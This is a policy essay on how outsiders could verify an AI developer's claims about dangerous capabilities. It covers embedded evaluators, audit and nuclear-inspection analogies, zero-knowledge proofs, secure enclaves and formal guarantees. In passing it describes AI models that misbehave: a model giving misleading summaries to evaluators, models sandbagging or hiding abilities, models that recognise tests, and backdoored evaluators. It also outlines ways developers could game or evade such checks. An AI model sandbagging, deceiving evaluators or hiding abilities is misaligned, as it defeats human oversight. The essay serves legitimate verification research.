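On the day Anthropic announced the partnership, a group of evaluators published an open letter with more than 100 signatories, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) lists five conditions for a credible arrangement. Neither METR's visits nor Accenture's appointment clearly meets all five.

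| The Forum's condition | METR at OpenAI | Accenture at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Independence: editorial control, no other significant business with the company, no pay that depends on findings | No fee, but free use of models, and OpenAI could redact the report | Anthropic pays directly, and the two have a large commercial partnership |
| Several evaluators with different expertise, free to disagree in public | One team of three | Anthropic says it will add others |
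| Openness about methods, access and findings, with redaction only for a limited time and for stated reasons | A detailed account, but OpenAI could redact any non-public information beyond the general terms | Anthropic says no standards for reporting exist yet |
| Protection from retaliation, including funding that survives a bad report | METR had future access in mind | The money comes from Anthropic |
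| The same access as highly privileged staff | Datasets on request | Access comparable to an employee's |

The last row may leave a gap, because an ordinary employee may not have access to the weights or the most sensitive training methods. B would care about exactly those for a red line on weapons.

Some of the signatories run evaluation organisations that might want this work, and a rule against other commercial business would be more likely to exclude a large consultancy than their organisations. The rule may still be a good one, but B should judge the conditions on their merits, not by the number of experts who signed.

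Anthropic says the partnership is not exclusive and that Accenture will do similar work for other developers. An evaluator with several clients depends less on each of them and can compare their practices, but it also learns the secrets of several rivals. A might reasonably worry that someone who had worked in its laboratory would later work in B's and still remember A's secrets, which a contract cannot prevent.

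The heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House on 29 September that commits their companies to independent external auditors, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. The accord is voluntary, though President Trump called it "morally binding". NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Mishandling Of Sensitive Information* mentions critics who objected to its reliance on self-regulation. The companies keep considerable control over what outsiders see, which risks they study and what they publish. If A refused its auditor's request for the weights, neither the auditor nor B could use the accord to compel A to share them.

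On 9 October, OpenAI said that it was still finalising contracts with outside assessors and would announce details in the coming weeks. No embedded evaluator appears to have published findings by December 2026. So far there are only shorter assessments of the older kind, such as METR's assessment of Claude Opus 5.5, which covered whether the model could speed up AI research and explicitly left out its alignment. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic could review and edit the summary, but METR approved the final text. That final approval matters a lot to B, because an evaluator who has it can refuse to sign a false clean result.

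### What staff may tell an evaluator

Evaluators learn a great deal from talking to a company's staff. METR spoke at some length with nine researchers at OpenAI, who explained, among other things, how the company had built the datasets. Such conversations require staff who feel free to talk, and a dispute at OpenAI soon raised doubts about whether they did.

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI said it had dismissed three researchers for mishandling sensitive information, including in work involving an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* names them as Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. All three worked on safety or on making models follow human intentions, and two had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack.

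The three disputed OpenAI's explanation, alleging that the company had used pretexts to punish them for speaking out about safety or working with outside researchers. Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him in his exit call that it no longer trusted him because he had been "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". He took this to imply that he had leaked the company's intellectual property, which he denied. He also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to end its relationship with METR, KJZZ reports. Korbak said he had repeatedly raised concerns about losing the ability to monitor agents' reasoning, according to RTTNews' *Former OpenAI Researchers Claim They Were Fired After Raising AI Safety Concerns* (2026).

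OpenAI's research leaders replied on 9 October in a note that Financial Express quotes at length in *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They said the investigation had uncovered a serious breach of trust that went beyond what the three had described in an open letter, and that the company had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. They repeated the commitment to embed outside assessors and pointed out that many OpenAI researchers already worked with such organisations. But they did not want to discuss the details publicly. According to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, OpenAI did not specify what kind of information the researchers had allegedly mishandled, or how.

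Both accounts could be partly true. A researcher might talk to an evaluator for good reasons and still share more than the rules allow, and a company might enforce its rules more strictly against people who annoy it. To judge the two accounts, an outsider would need to know what the three shared and what OpenAI's rules permitted, but OpenAI treats at least what they shared as confidential. So outsiders trying to judge whether OpenAI treats evaluators' contacts fairly face much the same difficulty as B does with A's test.

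Whoever is right, the dismissals may make other employees more cautious. An engineer who is unsure what they may disclose will probably say less than the rules allow, and the evaluator will not know what was left out. A company could reduce this caution by writing down what staff may tell an evaluator and promising not to punish anyone who follows those rules. The Forum's conditions call for candid private conversations with staff, but they protect only the evaluators from retaliation, and evaluators risk less than employees, who could lose their salary and perhaps shares.

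### Whose word would count

A could use a private evaluator, a government institute or an auditor required by law. Different relying parties would accept different evaluators.

A rival company in A's own country might well accept a private evaluator, especially one that examines both companies by the same method. At present, evaluators use different methods. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says that few organisations can carry out rigorous and secure assessments and that the lack of technical standards makes results hard to compare. Two evaluators may therefore both report that no red line was crossed after tests of very different strength. A government institute could set a common method, and two companies in the same country would have no obvious reason to suspect the institute of favouring either one.

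Members of the public cannot easily judge an evaluator's skill, so they have to rely more on signs of independence, such as METR's refusal to accept fees. A government institute doesn't need payment from the company either, but its government may want the country's AI industry to do well. If the law requires audits, a company cannot simply stop inviting an auditor who criticised it.

American state laws have gone only part of the way towards such a duty. According to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), California's SB 53 trusts companies to design their own safety practices and disclose evidence about them, and gives government bodies the power to verify their claims. It has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, and the Illinois law, SB 315, requires companies to undergo audits. The paper argues that California still needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation. An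 audit duty also leaves open who chooses the auditor. If a company can choose from twenty auditors and pays the one it picks, an auditor known for leniency could do good business.

Even the people who design these systems move between the two sides. One of the thirteen people who wrote *Trust but Verify* now works at Anthropic, and a member of its advisory group is now at OpenAI. Both did their work on the report before they moved, so the moves are not evidence of bias. But so few people have the necessary knowledge that an evaluator may be assessing a future employer.

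A rival state would probably accept none of the three. The private evaluator operates under the laws of A's country, whose government might order it to keep quiet. The government institute is part of the state that B's government suspects. A California or Illinois law gives a foreign government no right to see anything and no easy way to complain in court.

The difficulty is worst for weapons. The Frontier Model Forum says that third parties may be particularly helpful in highly specialised or classified areas, where developers may lack the data or expertise. For biological weapons, the most knowledgeable evaluator is likely to be a government institute with access to secret research. B's government has least reason to believe that institute about a model that A's government might want to use. B's government would want its own inspectors, or inspectors that both governments appoint, and the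 two states would have to agree to either arrangement.

### The comparison with financial audit

Defenders of evaluators can point out that other industries solved this problem long ago. Investors buy a company's shares without reading its ledgers because an auditor has read them. A commentary in Fortune (2026) makes this comparison in support of the FRONTIER Act, a bill that would place oversight outside the AI companies. According to the commentary, the law would create a market for independent verification that would attract engineers, auditors and eventually insurers, and verified models would come to have the kind of credibility that audited accounts have now.

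The comparison shows that outsiders can believe a claim about secret records, and that an auditor can be useful even though the company pays for the audit. But investors rely on more than the auditor's good character. Accounting rules define revenue and debt, the state licenses auditors, regulators inspect their work, and shareholders who lose money can sue. Brundage and colleagues find that even the best outside assessments of AI lack features that are standard in more established industries.

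Financial audit gained some of these features only after failures. Arthur Andersen approved the accounts of the energy company Enron while earning large consulting fees from it. After Enron collapsed in 2001, the United States barred auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit. The Forum's first condition would apply a similar rule to AI evaluators, and Accenture would not meet that condition as written.

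Nuclear inspection is a closer parallel to embedding. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at each working nuclear plant and rotates them after some years, partly to keep them from growing too close to the operator. The Commission gets most of its budget from fees that operators must pay by law, so an operator cannot cut off its funding after a bad report. AI companies could pay into a common fund on the same terms, which is roughly the long-term arrangement Anthropic says it wants.

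For incidents such as the Hugging Face attack, air accident investigation is the better precedent. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air accidents in the United States, lets manufacturers and airlines help gather the facts but writes the analysis itself. The Decoder reports that METR has called for AI companies to log misbehaviour systematically and investigate the most serious cases in depth, ideally through independent researchers. An investigator with the Board's powers would not have needed OpenAI's permission to ask about its safeguards. But accident investigators start from a known crash, whereas B wants to know whether A has a dangerous model that has not yet caused an incident.

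A financial auditor can also check a company's cash balance with its bank, but no outside party holds a comparable record of what a model can do. Suppliers of computing power could confirm how much training A paid for, but not what the model learned from it, so the evaluator has to rely on tests. Full access improves those tests, but they still have limits. AISI describes independent evaluations as a snapshot of a system's capabilities and vulnerabilities, and A may change its system the following week.

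The legal remedies behind financial audit are also weaker across borders. Shareholders can claim damages from an auditor who misled them, and this threat makes auditors careful. B's government would have little chance of suing an evaluator in A's country, and damages would be of little use if A's model had already helped someone build a weapon.

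## Confirming test results while the model and the test stay secret

If A and B cannot agree on a person to examine A's secrets, they might let a computer do it. The computer would run B's test on A's model and release only the score, with evidence that it ran the program both sides had approved. Under Premise 3, judging a test requires details of the model, the test and the conditions, but perhaps no person has to read them.

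### A test with both sides sealed

A first commits to one model by publishing a cryptographic commitment. To make it, A adds a secret random number to the file of weights and puts the result through a hash function, a program that turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. A then publishes the string. Changing a single weight would give a completely different string, and in practice nobody can find two models that share one, so A can't switch models unnoticed. B learns nothing about the model, because in practice nobody can work back from the string to the weights, and the random number stops anyone from confirming a guess about the file's contents.

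B likewise commits to its questions, its grading program and the pass mark. This protects A, because B cannot make the test harder after seeing the score. A has to commit first, because if A learned anything about the questions beforehand, it could train the model to fail them.

After the test runs, everyone else receives a statement that the model identified by one string scored, say, 38 on the test identified by another, along with evidence that the agreed program produced that score. The evidence can come from a zero-knowledge proof, which relies on mathematics, or a secure enclave, which relies on a chip.

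### Proving a score with mathematics

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here the statement would be that A has weights that match the published string and give a certain answer to a certain question.

Most of a language model's computation is multiplying large tables of numbers, so A mainly has to prove that it multiplied them correctly. Suppose A claims that X times W equals Y, where W holds secret weights. Redoing the multiplication would be slow and expose W. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (Wang, 2025) uses a shortcut that turns each side into a polynomial in z and compares the two at one random value of z. If Y is wrong, the polynomials differ, and two different polynomials of degree D agree at no more than D values. Since z is chosen from p possible values, a false Y passes with probability at most D/p,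 which is negligible because p has more than seventy digits. For tables with a thousand rows and columns, the shortcut reduces the number of equations A must prove from about a billion to about two million. Further cryptography keeps W hidden during the comparison.

*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto et al., 2024) applies such proofs to evaluations. A zkSNARK is a short zero-knowledge proof that needs no back-and-forth between the two sides. The paper's software converts a model into equations and proves that the model produced each answer. The paper also describes how to combine these proofs so that only the final score is revealed, although outsiders can still learn the general type of model.

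Their method was very slow for language models. A small image classifier with 19,800 parameters took 3.1 seconds per proof, while a language model with 250,000 parameters took 2,781 seconds, or about 46 minutes. The language model's proof also required a 219-gigabyte key file, though checking it took under three seconds. Each token the model writes needs its own proof, so proving 400 one-token answers in turn on the same machine would take almost 13 days. DeepSeek-V3, a large openly available model, has 2.7 million times as many parameters.

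Systems designed for language models do much better. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that one of them, zkLLM, needed 388 seconds to prove a single inference by Llama-2-7B, which has seven billion parameters. It also presents a far faster method, in which A commits to every intermediate value of the calculation and then reveals only a sample. Committing takes 5.8 milliseconds and checking takes about 12. But A must send the checker some of its weights and activations, which gives up part of the secrecy that B's check was supposed to preserve.

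Other recent work reduces the waiting time or the size of the proof. *NanoZK* (2026) proves each layer of a model separately, so many machines can work in parallel. Each layer's proof is about 6.9 kilobytes at the width of the smallest GPT-2 model. Wang's system handles an integer version of DeepSeek-V3 by merging many small proofs into one of constant size. A short proof is convenient for B, but producing it can still take A an enormous amount of computing. AISI's cyber tests allow a model up to 50 million tokens per task, and these results give no evidence that A could prove a run of that length on its newest model.

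Zero-knowledge proofs also do little to hide the test from A. A has to run the model and build the proof, so it sees B's questions. A has already committed to its weights, so it cannot train that model to fail them, but B can't safely reuse the questions for the next model. The position paper *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) finds that methods for outside evaluation generally protect evaluators' secrets poorly. A could instead prove a score on a test that it keeps secret itself, but South and colleagues call such results "information-free in a vacuum".

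### Running the test in a sealed machine

A secure enclave can hide both the model's weights and the test questions. The chip encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory, so even the company operating the computer cannot read it. The chip also hashes the software it loads and signs the hash with a secret key built in by the manufacturer. The model's owner and the test's owner each compare this signed report, called an attestation, with the program they approved, and send in their secrets only if the two match. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, acknowledge that some trust is still necessary, since the operator and the chip's manufacturer could collude to get around the protection.

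*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) presents a prototype built on Amazon's cloud. An enclave received an encrypted model and an encrypted test, ran them in isolation, and published the score with an attestation in a public log. The researchers compressed the model, Llama-3.1-8B, to fit and ran 500 prompts for each of three tests. The enclave had no graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that normally runs such models, and produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 on a GPU. With the enclave, 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 instead of $0.12, or about 48 times as much. The paper reports 21.7 times, but that figure matches its prices for an ordinary processor without the enclave. The researchers expect a version on suitable GPUs to cost as little as five times the normal price.

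The compressed model scored 51.4% on a general knowledge test and the full model 58.9%, though some of the gap came from other differences in the set-up. Compression still matters for a red line because, if A may choose a compressed version for the test, B could receive a valid attestation for a model less capable than the one A uses.

In 2024, the non-profit OpenMined had already tested a GPU with an enclave in a small trial with staff from AISI and Anthropic, as Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*. The participants used GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of a public biology dataset in place of real secrets. The process took 28 minutes. Transferring the files and running the test took 71 seconds, and the participants, all on one call, spent the rest of the time agreeing on what to run.

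The first test with real secrets on both sides came in 2026. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that Google DeepMind had let outsiders test Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a proprietary model, in an enclave on Google's cloud. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) used prompts that no model had ever processed, including some about biological and chemical weapons. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a separate test with its own prompts. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google could see neither institute's prompts nor the answers. The technical report gives no score, so the pilot is evidence only about the procedure.

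The pilot worked between organisations that were willing to trust one another to some extent. An enclave protects B's questions only if none of the software inside sends them out, but the code that runs A's model is also a trade secret. Trask and colleagues propose letting A hide parts of its code while the enclave checks that those parts call only approved, openly published functions that cannot communicate with the outside. Rewriting Gemini's code this way was too much work for the pilot, so some of it remained closed to inspection, which AVERI knew and accepted. B would be less willing to accept this, because closed code might copy out its questions or make the model answer badly.

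Google also signed and verified the attestations through its own services, and outsiders could not rebuild every part of the software to check its hash. This does not suggest that Google cheated, but a company in A's position would supply the model, the building, the computer and part of the evidence that the computer had not been tampered with.

| Trial | Model | Speed or cost | What still depends on trust |
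|---|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues | 250,000 parameters | 46 minutes to prove one token | A sees the questions |
| zkLLM | Llama-2-7B | 6.5 minutes to prove one inference | A sees the questions |
| Schnabl and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, compressed | About 48 times the GPU price | Both sides trust Amazon's hardware |
| Google's 2026 pilot | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Under 5% extra computing, by Nvidia's figure | Both sides trust the chipmakers, and the evaluator also trusts Google |

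### Attacks on the chips

In October 2025, academic researchers disclosed TEE.fail, an attack that extracts secret keys from Intel's and AMD's enclaves and can also undermine Nvidia's. The attacker puts a small device between a memory chip and its slot and watches the encrypted traffic. This requires physical access to the machine, as SecurityWeek reports, and control of the core of its operating system. But the attack is cheap and takes about three minutes, according to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025). The Hacker News (2025) notes that two similar attacks on older memory had appeared weeks earlier. SC Media reports that neither Intel nor AMD plans to issue a fix.

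A bank that rents an enclave can tolerate this weakness because the cloud company guards the building and has little reason to steal from its customers. But for A and B, the most likely attacker is the host. If A runs the test in its own data centre and extracts the signing key, it can run any program and attest that the enclave ran the agreed one. B could not trust the score, and A might also learn B's questions. If B hosts the test, B can steal the weights.

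Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on chips from several makers, so that each party can rely on the one it trusts most. That makes the score more credible but the secrets less safe, because compromising any one chip is enough to leak them. It also helps B less if A is American, because Intel, AMD and Nvidia are American too.

The remaining option is a machine that neither side can access alone. Baker and colleagues say that small computing clusters that both parties can physically guard still need to be built. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart hope for tamper-proof enclosures that destroy a chip if anyone opens them. They think engineers could design and test one version for existing chips in under two years, but warn that today's AI chips may not withstand attacks by a well-resourced state.

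### Whether the tested model is the one in use

Even a perfect sealed test shows only that one of A's models got the score. B also needs binding, which is evidence that A's customers and government use that same model.

South and colleagues propose letting anyone who has received an answer from A's public service challenge it by demanding a proof that the committed weights produced it. A can reply to users at once and build a proof later, only if somebody asks. Suppose A secretly uses another model for 1% of requests. If B challenges 300 answers at random, it will catch at least one substitution with a probability of 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. But if A reserves the other model for its own government, B will receive none of that model's answers and so cannot challenge them.

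In Schnabl and colleagues' scheme, the public service runs in an enclave that loads a model only if its hash matches the audited model's hash. Every answer comes with an attestation that links it to the audit, so the check doesn't depend on anyone being suspicious. However, A would have to run its entire service in enclaves, and the attestations would still not cover a copy of the weights on another computer. Showing that no such copy exists is a separate and harder problem, called completeness.

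The hash of the weights also leaves out much of what determines how dangerous a model is. A user can add a better laboratory-planning program or a cleverer prompt without changing the weights. A could include its own instructions, tools and filters in the commitment, but it can't include what users will write. Any change to the weights changes the hash, so even a harmless correction would require a new test, and A's engineers may make such corrections every week.

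B wants the test to use a version of the model that does not refuse dangerous requests, but A's customers get a version trained to refuse them. The two versions have different weights and different hashes, so a commitment cannot show that they are closely related. A could test a weak model that never refuses and deploy a strong one that does.

An enclave could solve this by doing the training as well. Schnabl and colleagues' protocol includes a preparation step, in which an enclave compresses the committed model and attests that the new version came from the old one. They say the step could also cover further training. B's program could then remove the refusals from the deployed model inside the enclave and test the result. This would confirm that the right version was tested and provide much of the elicitation B wants.

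Mathematical proofs of training may eventually do the same without relying on a chip. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) estimates how much computation they would take for models with 125 million to 13 billion parameters. It bases these estimates on summed benchmarks of individual operations on artificial data, not on complete training runs. The developer computes the commitment to its weights once, on release, and can reuse it in later audits.

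### What nuclear inspectors worked out

Arms-control experts have faced a similar problem with nuclear warheads. A country that promises to dismantle a warhead must convince inspectors that the container holds a real one, but a detailed measurement would reveal the warhead's design. In the 1990s, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency began to develop information barriers, devices that measure a warhead's radiation and show the inspector only a red or green light. The host worries that the device secretly records the measurement, and the inspector worries that the host has rigged it to show green. A and B would have the same two worries about an enclave.

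In 2014, Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a way to avoid measuring the secret. The inspector obtains a template, a warhead that everyone accepts as genuine, perhaps because the inspector picked it at random from a deployed missile. One array of detectors is placed behind the template and another behind the object being tested. The host secretly loads every detector with a starting count that is the complement of what the template should add, then fires neutrons through both objects.

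Suppose 300 neutrons should reach one detector. The host loads it with 700 beforehand, so it ends at about 1,000. A detector behind a thinner part of the warhead might start at 400 and receive 600. If the object matches the template, every detector ends at about 1,000, and the inspector learns nothing about the warhead's shape. If the object lets 400 neutrons through where the template lets through 300, the detector there ends at 1,100.

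A cheating host might prepare starting counts that make a fake pass the test. The host therefore prepares two sets, and the inspector randomly chooses which goes behind the template and which behind the object. If only one set works for the fake, the host has a 50% chance of being caught in each round, and its chance of avoiding detection for ten rounds is 1 in 1,024. In 2016, Sébastien Philippe, Goldston, Glaser and Francesco d'Errico demonstrated the technique with cubes of steel and aluminium instead of warheads. Their detectors contained droplets that turn into visible bubbles when neutrons hit them, so the test did not rely on electronics to protect the secret.

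The protocol checks whether two objects are the same. A and B can already check this for models by comparing hashes, which is what binding does. The protocol doesn't help B decide whether A's model is dangerous, because there is no template for a dangerous ability. Two models with entirely different weights can both explain how to culture a pathogen, and a small change to a model's weights may add or remove that ability.

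B's task also differs from the inspectors' because B wants to confirm that something is absent, not present. Arms control has some experience with this. Under the New START treaty, American and Russian inspectors could use neutron detectors to confirm that an object declared non-nuclear really was. This works because plutonium emits neutrons whether or not its owner wants it to, although shielding can interfere. A model gives off no comparable signal of an ability it isn't using, so B has to get the model to use the ability, and A may have trained it not to.

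### A correct score on a weak test

Sealed evaluation proves that a program computed a score correctly, but not that the test would have caught a crossed red line. South and colleagues acknowledge that an attestation is "only as useful as the evaluation itself". Similarly, Baker and colleagues argue that for agreements, someone must separately show that satisfying the technical rule achieves the political aim.

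Sealing the test could lower B's estimate of the chance of a crossing after a clean result from 14.9% to 9%, still well above the 2.4% B was aiming for. Earlier, B put the detection probability of A's biology test at 0.30, the product of five estimates. With a sealed test, B can write the questions and the grading program itself and have the refusals removed inside the enclave. If all of this works, B might raise three of the estimates, for the tasks, the version of the model, and the grading and reporting, to 0.98 each. Its estimates for elicitation (0.70) and for a deliberately hidden ability (0.90) would stay the same. The product would then be 0.59, which gives the 9% figure.

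Sealing can also make elicitation worse. Software in an enclave must not send messages out, so the model is tested without the open internet, which a real user could use. And if only the score comes out, nobody can see why the model failed. In Schnabl and colleagues' trial, the compressed model's score on the knowledge test rose from 51.4% to 57.4% when they left out answers that the grading program could not read, so the six-point difference may have been largely due to formatting rather than ignorance. In a sealed weapons test, the same fault would make a dangerous model look safer, so A would have no reason to complain about it.

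B can guard against some of this by having its program release a few harmless figures, such as the number of unreadable answers, crashed runs and tokens used. B could also include control questions about ordinary chemistry, which any capable model should get right. Each extra figure gives A more to review before it approves the program, but none reveals much about the weights.

A public log makes it harder for A to run the sealed test several times and report only the best result. This is still possible, because whoever hosts an enclave can switch it off before a bad result leaves. B would have to treat an unfinished run, much like a report that A had blocked, as a reason to ask questions.

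### Why red teaming is hard to seal

A fixed list of questions suits a sealed test because nobody needs to read the answers while it runs. A red team can hardly work without seeing the replies, because its members use them to decide what to try next. For example, they might notice that the model seems more helpful about veterinary medicine than about human disease, and follow that lead.

An enclave can let the testers read the model's replies while hiding them from A. In Google's pilot, AVERI's staff decrypted the replies and judged them. This protects the test but not the model's dangerous knowledge, so A still has to find testers it trusts with that knowledge. A determined tester may also learn about the model itself from its replies. The scheme by Schnabl and colleagues leaves this risk open.

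Approving the testers' programs is also slow. In the 2024 trial, the two sides needed almost half an hour to set up and agree on one simple computation. If a red team changed its tools a hundred times and A reviewed every change at that pace, the reviews would take nearly 47 hours. A could approve a class of changes in advance, but the broader the class, the more easily B's testers could slip in a program that extracts something A wants to keep secret.

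The limit that A and B agreed on has the same difficulty, because the people in the trial have to read the model's advice, and an enclave cannot stop them from remembering it. A and B could keep everything inside the machine by replacing the trial with a test in which the model plans the work by itself. But that test would measure something different, since a model that plans badly alone may still help a person a great deal.

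### An AI evaluator that reports only a verdict

A and B could instead load the mutually trusted AI evaluator that Scher and Thiergart suggest into the enclave beside A's model. The evaluator would question the model, read the dangerous answers, change its approach, perhaps train the model further, and then report only "crossed" or "not crossed". Both sides would then erase the evaluator. No human would have seen the weights or the answers, and B could not use the evaluator later.

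This is the only proposal here that would let an evaluator red-team A's model without revealing what it saw to anyone outside the machine. A one-word verdict also leaks very little, because it carries a single bit of information. Even if B had rigged the evaluator to output "crossed" whenever A's model had a certain design, B would learn the answer to only one yes-or-no question per run, and A could limit the number of runs.

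It is hard to build an evaluator that both A and B trust. If A trained it, B will suspect that it contains a backdoor that makes it clear any model that sends a secret signal, and B may have no practical way to find one. If B trained it, A will expect false accusations. They could train it together from openly available data and code, but it might be weaker than the model it examines. An evaluator that is worse at biology than A's model may fail to recognise a good answer, and a persuasive model might sway it from an unfavourable conclusion.

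METR's investigators at OpenAI could catch some of GPT-5.6 Sol's misleading summaries by checking them against the transcripts, but nobody can make that check when an evaluator reports only a verdict.

A and B could each supply an evaluator and count the model as clean only if neither evaluator reports a crossing. B would then not have to trust A's evaluator. To deal with false accusations, they could require an evaluator that reports a crossing to hand over the conversation that shows it. A few biologists from both sides would read it under guard. One transcript is a small disclosure, and it would settle the matter if the answers really would help someone build a weapon.

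A verdict of "not crossed" comes with no such transcript, so B's confidence in it has to come from the evaluator's record on other models. Suppose A and B test the evaluator on models in which they have deliberately hidden abilities. To show with 95% confidence that it catches at least 90% of such models, it would have to catch 29 out of 29 (0.9^29 is just under 0.05). A and B could avoid breaking their own agreement by hiding harmless abilities, such as skill with viruses that infect only bacteria. Human testers did poorly in the sandbagging contest by Taylor and colleagues, so 29 in a row would be remarkable. Even that result would apply only to the ways of hiding abilities that A and B had thought of.

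## What a formal proof would let outsiders check

A formal guarantee would not depend on what the testers had thought of. If A could prove that no user input can get more than the permitted help from its model, B would not have to ask how hard the testers tried, whether the model detected the test or whether A had planted a trigger.

Dalrymple and colleagues build such guarantees from a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. B would have to accept the world model and the specification before a proof could change its mind.

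### An incubator that never overheats

Suppose a small neural network controls the heater of a laboratory incubator. In the world model, the incubator cools halfway towards the room's 20 degrees each minute, and the heater then adds the number of degrees the network outputs. The safety specification is that the temperature stays at or below 40 degrees in every minute. The verifier has to prove that the specification holds with this particular network in control.

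The incubator can't overheat if the network never adds more than 10 degrees when the temperature is 40 or below. In one minute, an incubator that starts at 40 degrees cools to 30 and then warms to at most 40, and one that starts cooler ends below 40. The same reasoning applies to every later minute, so the proof covers every starting temperature up to 40 for any length of time, while a test could cover only some starting temperatures over a few weeks.

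However, the proof is about the incubator in the world model. If the room warms to 30 degrees in summer, the real incubator cools only from 40 to 35, the heater may add 10, and the temperature reaches 45, even though every step of the proof is still correct.

Engineers can measure a room's temperature and write a specification for it in one line. For harder cases, Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options for the world model, the specification and the verifier by how much safety each would give. World models range from a learned simulator that nobody can inspect to models that experts have fully audited or derived from the laws of physics. Specifications range from the intuitions of human judges to a complete account of everything people might want. Verifiers range from improvised tests to proofs short enough for a person to read. A strong verifier can't make up for a poor world model, so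 B should judge A's guarantee by its weakest part.

### An average and a bound on every case

A test with a fixed list of questions estimates how often the model's answers are unsafe on average. In his 2024 thesis, Dalrymple asks instead for a bound that holds separately for every condition in a stated family, which may be infinite. In simplified form, the two claims are:

Test: the average of P(unsafe answer to q) over the questions q in a finite set Q is at most p.

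Guarantee: P(unsafe outcome under C) ≤ p for every condition C in the family I.

Suppose there are 100 kinds of request, and A's model always gives an unsafe answer to one kind and never to the others. On a test with equally many questions of each kind, 1% of its answers are unsafe, so it passes if the limit is 1%. It could not meet a guarantee of at most 1% unsafe answers for every kind of request, because for one kind the rate is 100%.

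The guarantee has the same form as A's claim about the red line, which is that the help H(x, t, m) stays within the limit for every input, tool and modification. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test undermines testing, but it could not meet the guarantee because the family includes ordinary use. The same is true of a model with a dangerous backdoor, because the trigger is one of the inputs.

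An infinite family can still leave things out, just as the infinitely many temperatures from 0 to 40 degrees do not include 41. If A's family includes every possible message but no further training, A might prove its guarantee even though a thief could retrain the model as a weapons adviser in an afternoon. B should therefore read the definition of the family first.

### Hard to find, easy to check

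Finding the factors of 8,051 by hand takes a couple of dozen divisions. But anyone given 83 and 97 can check them with a single multiplication, without trusting the person who found them or knowing how that person did it.

A proof certificate does the same for a formal guarantee. A could spend heavily on computing and use secret methods to find the certificate, but B needs only the certificate itself, the system it describes and a checking program. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that such a program can be a few hundred lines long, so B's engineers could read all of it or write their own.

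This lets A use an AI system that nobody trusts to search for proofs, which is central to Dalrymple's plan. The checker rejects any faulty certificate the system produces, whereas METR's investigators could only spot-check the summaries that GPT-5.6 Sol wrote for them.

B also doesn't need to know how many times A tried, because a proof that passes the checker is valid even if A's previous 999 attempts failed. With tests, A can run five and publish only the one its model passed. B can safely ignore failed proof attempts only if A and B fix the specification and the world model beforehand. Otherwise A could keep changing the assumptions until it found some under which its model counts as safe.

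Even if a certificate is much easier to check than to find, checking it may still take a lot of computation. One common method splits the possible inputs into regions and proves a bound for each. Splitting the range of each input in half gives 1,024 regions for 10 inputs and about 10^30 for 100 inputs. Good methods avoid most of the splitting, but a certificate for a large network could still be too big to store.

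In May 2026, ARIA published *Safeguarded AI: Programme Thesis v2.0* (Ammann, 2026), a revised thesis by Nora Ammann, the programme's current director. It describes a more compact alternative, the neural certificate, which is a mathematical function that engineers train instead of writing by hand. If the function has certain properties, the system must be safe. Checking those properties takes far less work than finding the function.

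When a proof isn't feasible, an estimate may have to be enough. In a later version of the 2024 thesis, Dalrymple also accepts some methods that are guaranteed to reach the right answer only if they run forever. The certificate is then a record of the calculation. Its random numbers come from a public source, so A can't keep rerunning the calculation until it gets a lucky result. B can confirm that A calculated correctly, but may not know how far the estimate was from the true answer when A stopped.

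### What A would still have to disclose

To judge A's test, B wanted to see the questions, the transcripts, the training methods and much else. A proof that covers every input makes most of this unnecessary. The proof is about the finished network, so B doesn't need to know how A trained it, and it involves no test runs that A could leave out. To that extent, premise 5 is correct that a certificate requires less disclosure.

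However, A must let B see the specification and the world model. B can't tell what a proof of "no harm" establishes unless B knows how A defined harm and what A assumed about the world. Sharing these would not by itself reveal how A builds its AI models.

The weights are a bigger obstacle. In the incubator example, B has to confirm that the network never adds more than 10 degrees, and a checker cannot do this without the network's weights. For the same check on A's model, A would have to hand over the model's weights, which are A's most valuable secret. A sealed machine could run the checker for A, but then B would again have to trust the chip.

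A zero-knowledge proof might avoid this. Dalrymple mentions in a footnote that parties who distrust each other might use such proofs to verify that a system meets its specification, at a "substantial but declining computational cost". *Private, Verifiable, and Auditable AI Systems* (2025), a thesis, develops zero-knowledge techniques for claims about AI systems more generally. A would prove that it has a network matching its published string, and a certificate for that network that the agreed checker accepts. A could search for the certificate in the ordinary way and use the computationally intensive cryptography only for the check.

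Even so, the check could be impractical for a large model. zkLLM took several minutes to prove a single inference, and a safety check has to cover whole ranges of inputs. A could use the same cryptography to hide its world model, but then B would learn only that A's model is safe in some world that A had imagined.

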